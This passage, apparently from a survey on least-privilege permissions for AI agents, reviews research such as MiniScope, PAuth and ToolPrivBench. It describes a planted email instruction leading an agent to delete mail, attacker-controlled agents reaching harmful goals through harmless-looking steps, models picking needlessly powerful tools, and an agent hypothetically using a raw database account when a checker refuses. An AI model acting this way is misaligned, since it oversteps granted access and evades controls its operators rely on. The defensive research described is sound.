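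This was the case for 29.8% to 33.3% of the Graph tasks, depending on the type of authorisation, and for 3.2% of the Google tasks. Google's permissions are more finely divided, which probably explains much of the difference. These percentages cover the tasks in the tables, and real agents may meet the problem more or less often. Many tasks also share the same choices. The 147 affected tasks in one Graph mode had only 51 different sets of alternatives between them.

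One of the Google examples is a task that reads information about projects in BigQuery, a data analysis service. Two permissions are minimal:

| Permission | Methods allowed | Methods that change something | Services reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| `bigquery` | 286 | 144 | 10 |
| `cloud-platform.read-only` | 565 | 61 | 27 |

A company worried about damage might prefer the second, while one worried about leaks might prefer the first. Microsoft gives each permission a privilege level from 1 to 4, but these levels often don't help with the choice. For a task that lists and creates OAuth permissions, one minimal grant allows 355 operations and another allows 11, yet Microsoft puts both at level 4.

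Xu also asked six frontier models to choose from lists that mixed minimal grants with larger ones. They picked a minimal grant 99.0% of the time. But in 22.1% of decisions, another option on the list was no worse on any of Xu's measures (operations, changes, services and administrative functions) and better on at least one. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves a grant.

On Google's tables, an agent that asks for the narrowest available permission at each step rarely gets a larger grant than if it had known the later steps. In 23,448 simulated Google workflows, a program that did this ended up with the smallest grant for the whole workflow at least 98.8% of the time.

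### Working out permissions from the task

The quickest way to choose permissions is to compare the wording of the task with descriptions of the tools. *CAPMAS* (2026) does this with a text encoder, a model that turns texts into lists of numbers so that related texts get similar numbers. The encoder might match "Salary of Project Phoenix lead" with a tool that searches for projects by name. The best version found the privileges a task needed about 91% of the time, in 17 milliseconds, while selecting at most 10 of 3,176 tools. But a matching tool can return far too much. For example, a tool that runs SQL on the clinic's database would match almost any question about patients. Zhou and Zhang add that cryptography can stop an agent from passing on more than it was given, but that the original selection may still depend on a model.

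Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured errors in both directions. Under this design, an agent gets a permission only if its department may have it, a classifier predicts that the task needs it, and no company rule forbids the combination. The idea, from Noyan, in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, is that an agent cannot misuse a credential it does not have. The evaluation used 600 invented office tasks, each labelled with the permissions it needed out of a list of 15. Two classifiers, a small model trained for the job and a general-purpose one, gave these results on 100 tasks held back for testing:

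| Classifier | Tasks given a permission they did not need | Tasks denied a permission they needed |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large, trained on 500 tasks | 23% | 21% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, shown six examples | 42% | 11% |

Before the experiments, Noyan decided that a usable system must deny needed permissions in fewer than 10% of tasks and have a precision of at least 0.90, meaning roughly that nine in ten of the permissions it grants are needed. Neither classifier met both conditions at any of the six settings tested. Limits by department alone still removed 27.9% of risk-weighted access, and adding the trained classifier raised this to 84.4%, though that figure includes permissions it should have granted.

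At the recommended setting, a quarter of the trained classifier's unnecessary grants were for a single permission, `database_read`. Even when a task needs to read the database, this permission would give too much access at the clinic, where each task should reach only the rows and columns it needs. A classifier can't limit access that narrowly unless the permissions it chooses from do.

MiniScope, by Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, starts from the agent's plan instead of the user's words. The agent lists the calls it intends to make, and an ordinary program finds the cheapest set of scopes that allows them all, where a scope's cost is the number of methods it allows:

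```
minimise   the total cost of the chosen scopes
so that    at least one chosen scope allows each call in the plan
```

Choosing the lowest-cost scope for each call separately can give a higher total cost than necessary. Suppose a scope with cost 5 allows one call, a scope with cost 6 allows another, and a scope with cost 8 allows both. Choosing separately gives a total of 11, while the third scope alone gives 8. Xu's simulated workflows suggest that such cases are rare on Google's tables. Xu also points out that MiniScope uses its cost formula to settle ties and does not discuss whether the lowest-cost set is the only reasonable one.

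Zhu and colleagues gave language models the same job for ten real applications. Three commercial models matched the program's answer 70% to 83% of the time, and two open models did so 20% to 34% of the time. Some wrong answers allowed too much access and others too little. The researchers also used MiniScope to examine the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services, and found six that requested more permissions than their tools needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, could change and delete emails although it was advertised only for reading them.

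MiniScope asks the user before granting any new permission. In one of the paper's examples, an email contains a planted instruction to delete the email after replying. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, MiniScope determines that deletion needs full access to the inbox, and the user can refuse. This protection depends on users reading the request. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one company's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. MiniScope also does not block planted instructions that need only permissions the agent already has.

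A language model can also write a new policy for each task. *Contextual Agent Security* (2025) presents Conseca, which generates policies to suit the context and purpose of the agent's work, because people could not write rules for every situation beforehand. According to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, Conseca's guarantees depend on the model that writes the policy being safe. Conseca also checks one action at a time, so an agent under an attacker's control could guess what the policy allows and reach a harmful goal through steps that each look harmless.

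The most precise method so far is PAuth. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, give the example of a user who wants to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account if the balance is over $1,000. Chase's own language model translates the signed request into a short program. Ordinary code then extracts the conditions for the one call that Chase should expect, which the paper calls a slice:

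```
balance = Citi.getBalance(user)
require balance > 1000
Chase.transfer(from user, to Citi, balance / 4)
```

Citi signs the balance it reports, so the agent can't alter it. If the balance is $1,200, Chase accepts a $300 payment to Citi. If the agent tries to pay $301, or pay somebody else, Chase asks the user first.

In tests on 100 tasks, PAuth stopped all 634 calls that departed from the task. It let 71 of the tasks run without asking the user anything. The other 29 left out details or referred to a file, and all of them ran once the researchers rewrote them to include the missing information. The tasks were unusually well specified even before the rewriting, and four different models correctly translated every task they tried.

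A slice comes close to the theoretical least grant, because it allows one call with particular values. A database could perhaps do the same for "what does Ben owe?", but not for "look into odd bills on the East ward", where the agent has to decide what counts as odd. PAuth also sends the text of the task to every service involved. If Rao asked for Ben's payment plan and a box of gloves in one message, the glove supplier would also receive the part about Ben.

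*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that a manipulated prompt could produce a broader slice than the user intended. It also recommends judging such systems on wrongful refusals and the burden on users, as well as on the attacks they prevent.

### Permissions that change during a task

A system can guard against planted instructions by fixing an agent's permissions before the agent reads anything. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) does this for coding agents. A model predicts an upper limit on permissions for the whole task before any files or tool results are available, and the agent's helpers can receive permissions only within that limit. The drawback is that the prediction cannot use anything the agent learns later.

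In *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), the main agent learns through training to give its helpers less access. In one example, three helpers checked whether a reported boundary change was justified, one from satellite images, one from survey data and one from legal documents. After training, the main agent gave each helper only the tools and folders for its own part, and the task still succeeded.

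Parkinson and colleagues describe an agent with a common type of GitHub token that lets it use about 40 tools in every repository its user can reach. Sixteen of those tools can make changes. The agent needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository, but if its next task is to fix a failing build, it has to write code. They propose starting the agent with a few permissions and letting it borrow more for a limited time, at a visible price deducted from a budget.

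The price rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination of abilities. One such combination is reading untrusted content, reading private data, and sending data out or changing something. The price is 1.5 times the normal rate once the agent has one of these three abilities and three times the normal rate once it has two. The agent can never get the third. Giving an ability back does not lower the price, because the agent may still remember what it read. Nobody has yet tested how well this works.

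### Agents that choose a stronger tool than they need

Even when each permission is justified, an agent may use a more powerful tool than its task requires. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) found that this is common in ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 scenarios that each offer three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones. Any of the six can complete the task alone. For instance, an agent can change an employee's manager through the normal personnel system or by writing directly to the company's database. Six of the 11 models tested chose an unnecessarily powerful tool in more than 30% of scenarios, and temporary failures made the problem worse.

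In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with eight models. They added a label to each tool, such as "administer, cost 9/10", and in some runs also told the model to prefer the least privilege. The first call to each ordinary tool failed, but a second call would have worked. The table shows results for five of the models. "Too early" is the percentage of scenarios in which the model used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones, and "safe" is the percentage it completed without any powerful tool.

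| Model | Too early, no help | Too early, labels | Too early, labels and instruction | Safe, no help | Safe, labels | Safe, labels and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4 | 19.1 | 2.9 | 18.8 | 21.5 | 51.1 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6 | 5.7 | 0.9 | 3.9 | 5.7 | 30.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0 | 5.5 | 1.7 | 5.5 | 14.2 | 30.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 | 2.4 | 0.0 | 50.9 | 52.4 | 65.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 11.9 | 14.7 | 20.0 |

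Labels alone mostly delayed the use of powerful tools. Many models tried all three ordinary tools and used a powerful one after each had failed once. The instruction helped more, probably because it also told the models to retry at the same level. It worked better without the labels for GPT-5.2 and Claude, which then completed 68.9% and 30.0% of scenarios safely. Claude's figures for safe completion were low because it usually tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the failure rather than use a powerful one. Labels that gave response times instead of privilege did not reduce early use of powerful tools in any model.

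A refusal from a query checker might have a similar effect. If Rao's agent had both a checked query tool and an unrestricted database account, it might use the account whenever the checker refused a query. No label would reliably prevent this, so the clinic should not give the agent the account.

### Writing a policy and checking it

Someone still has to write the policy that sets the outer limit for every task. In *Access Control for Database Applications*, Zhang, Panda and Shenker (2023) argue that research has concentrated on enforcing policies and neglected the problems operators face in creating a policy, judging whether it protects the right data, and finding out why it blocked a query.

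Applications often already contain a policy, scattered through their code. In the paper's example, a calendar application checks that a user attends an event before fetching its details. A person could turn this check into two views, one of the events each user attends and one of the details of those events. But doing this by hand for a whole application is slow and error-prone, as the work on Blockaid showed.

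The researchers later built Ote, which extracts the policy automatically from applications written with Ruby on Rails, a popular web framework. Ote runs the application many times and records each query along with the conditions that led to it. After each run, a solver looks for an input that would make the program take a different branch. Suppose a course website fetches a class's grades only after checking that the user is an instructor on that course. Ote can combine the check and the query into one view:

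```
SELECT g.* FROM grades g
JOIN roles r ON r.course_id = g.course_id
WHERE r.is_instructor AND r.user_id = current_user
```

An ideal policy would allow every query the application can send and reveal as little else as possible. No algorithm can achieve this for every program. Ote also takes shortcuts, such as trying databases with at most two rows per table and having a language model pick out branches that do not affect data access. It can therefore miss queries or conditions, so a person has to review the result. Even so, on two applications Ote exposed errors in policies that the researchers had written by hand, including views that showed sensitive data to the wrong users. Reviewing the extracted policies also uncovered a bug the researchers had introduced that silently disabled an access check.

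Zhang and colleagues suggest judging a policy by two tests that do not depend on guessing what a user already believes. The first is whether the permitted views could make a possible answer to a secret question certain, and the second is whether they could rule one out. For example, a view listing everyone aged 60 or over makes it certain that anyone on it is over 18, while a view listing everyone over 18 rules out that anyone missing from it is 60. So far, algorithms for these tests exist only for simple queries.

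When a policy blocks a query, the checker's proof is a pair of databases that would give different answers, which people find hard to interpret. The researchers propose that the checker suggest repairs instead, such as a new view, a narrower query, or a check to run first. These suggestions might suit agents even better than developers. If Rao's agent requested Ben's bill too soon, the checker could return a suggestion to look up Rao's appointments and try again. The agent should not be able to apply suggested policy changes, since that would let it approve its own access.

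Extraction works for a web application because its code contains the checks, but an agent has no such code. A policy inferred from a log of the agent's past queries could allow too much, because the agent may have read more than it needed. The clinic would do better to extract the policy from the software its doctors already use and apply it to their agents. Rao's agent would then have the same limits as Rao, and the clinic could tighten them for each task.
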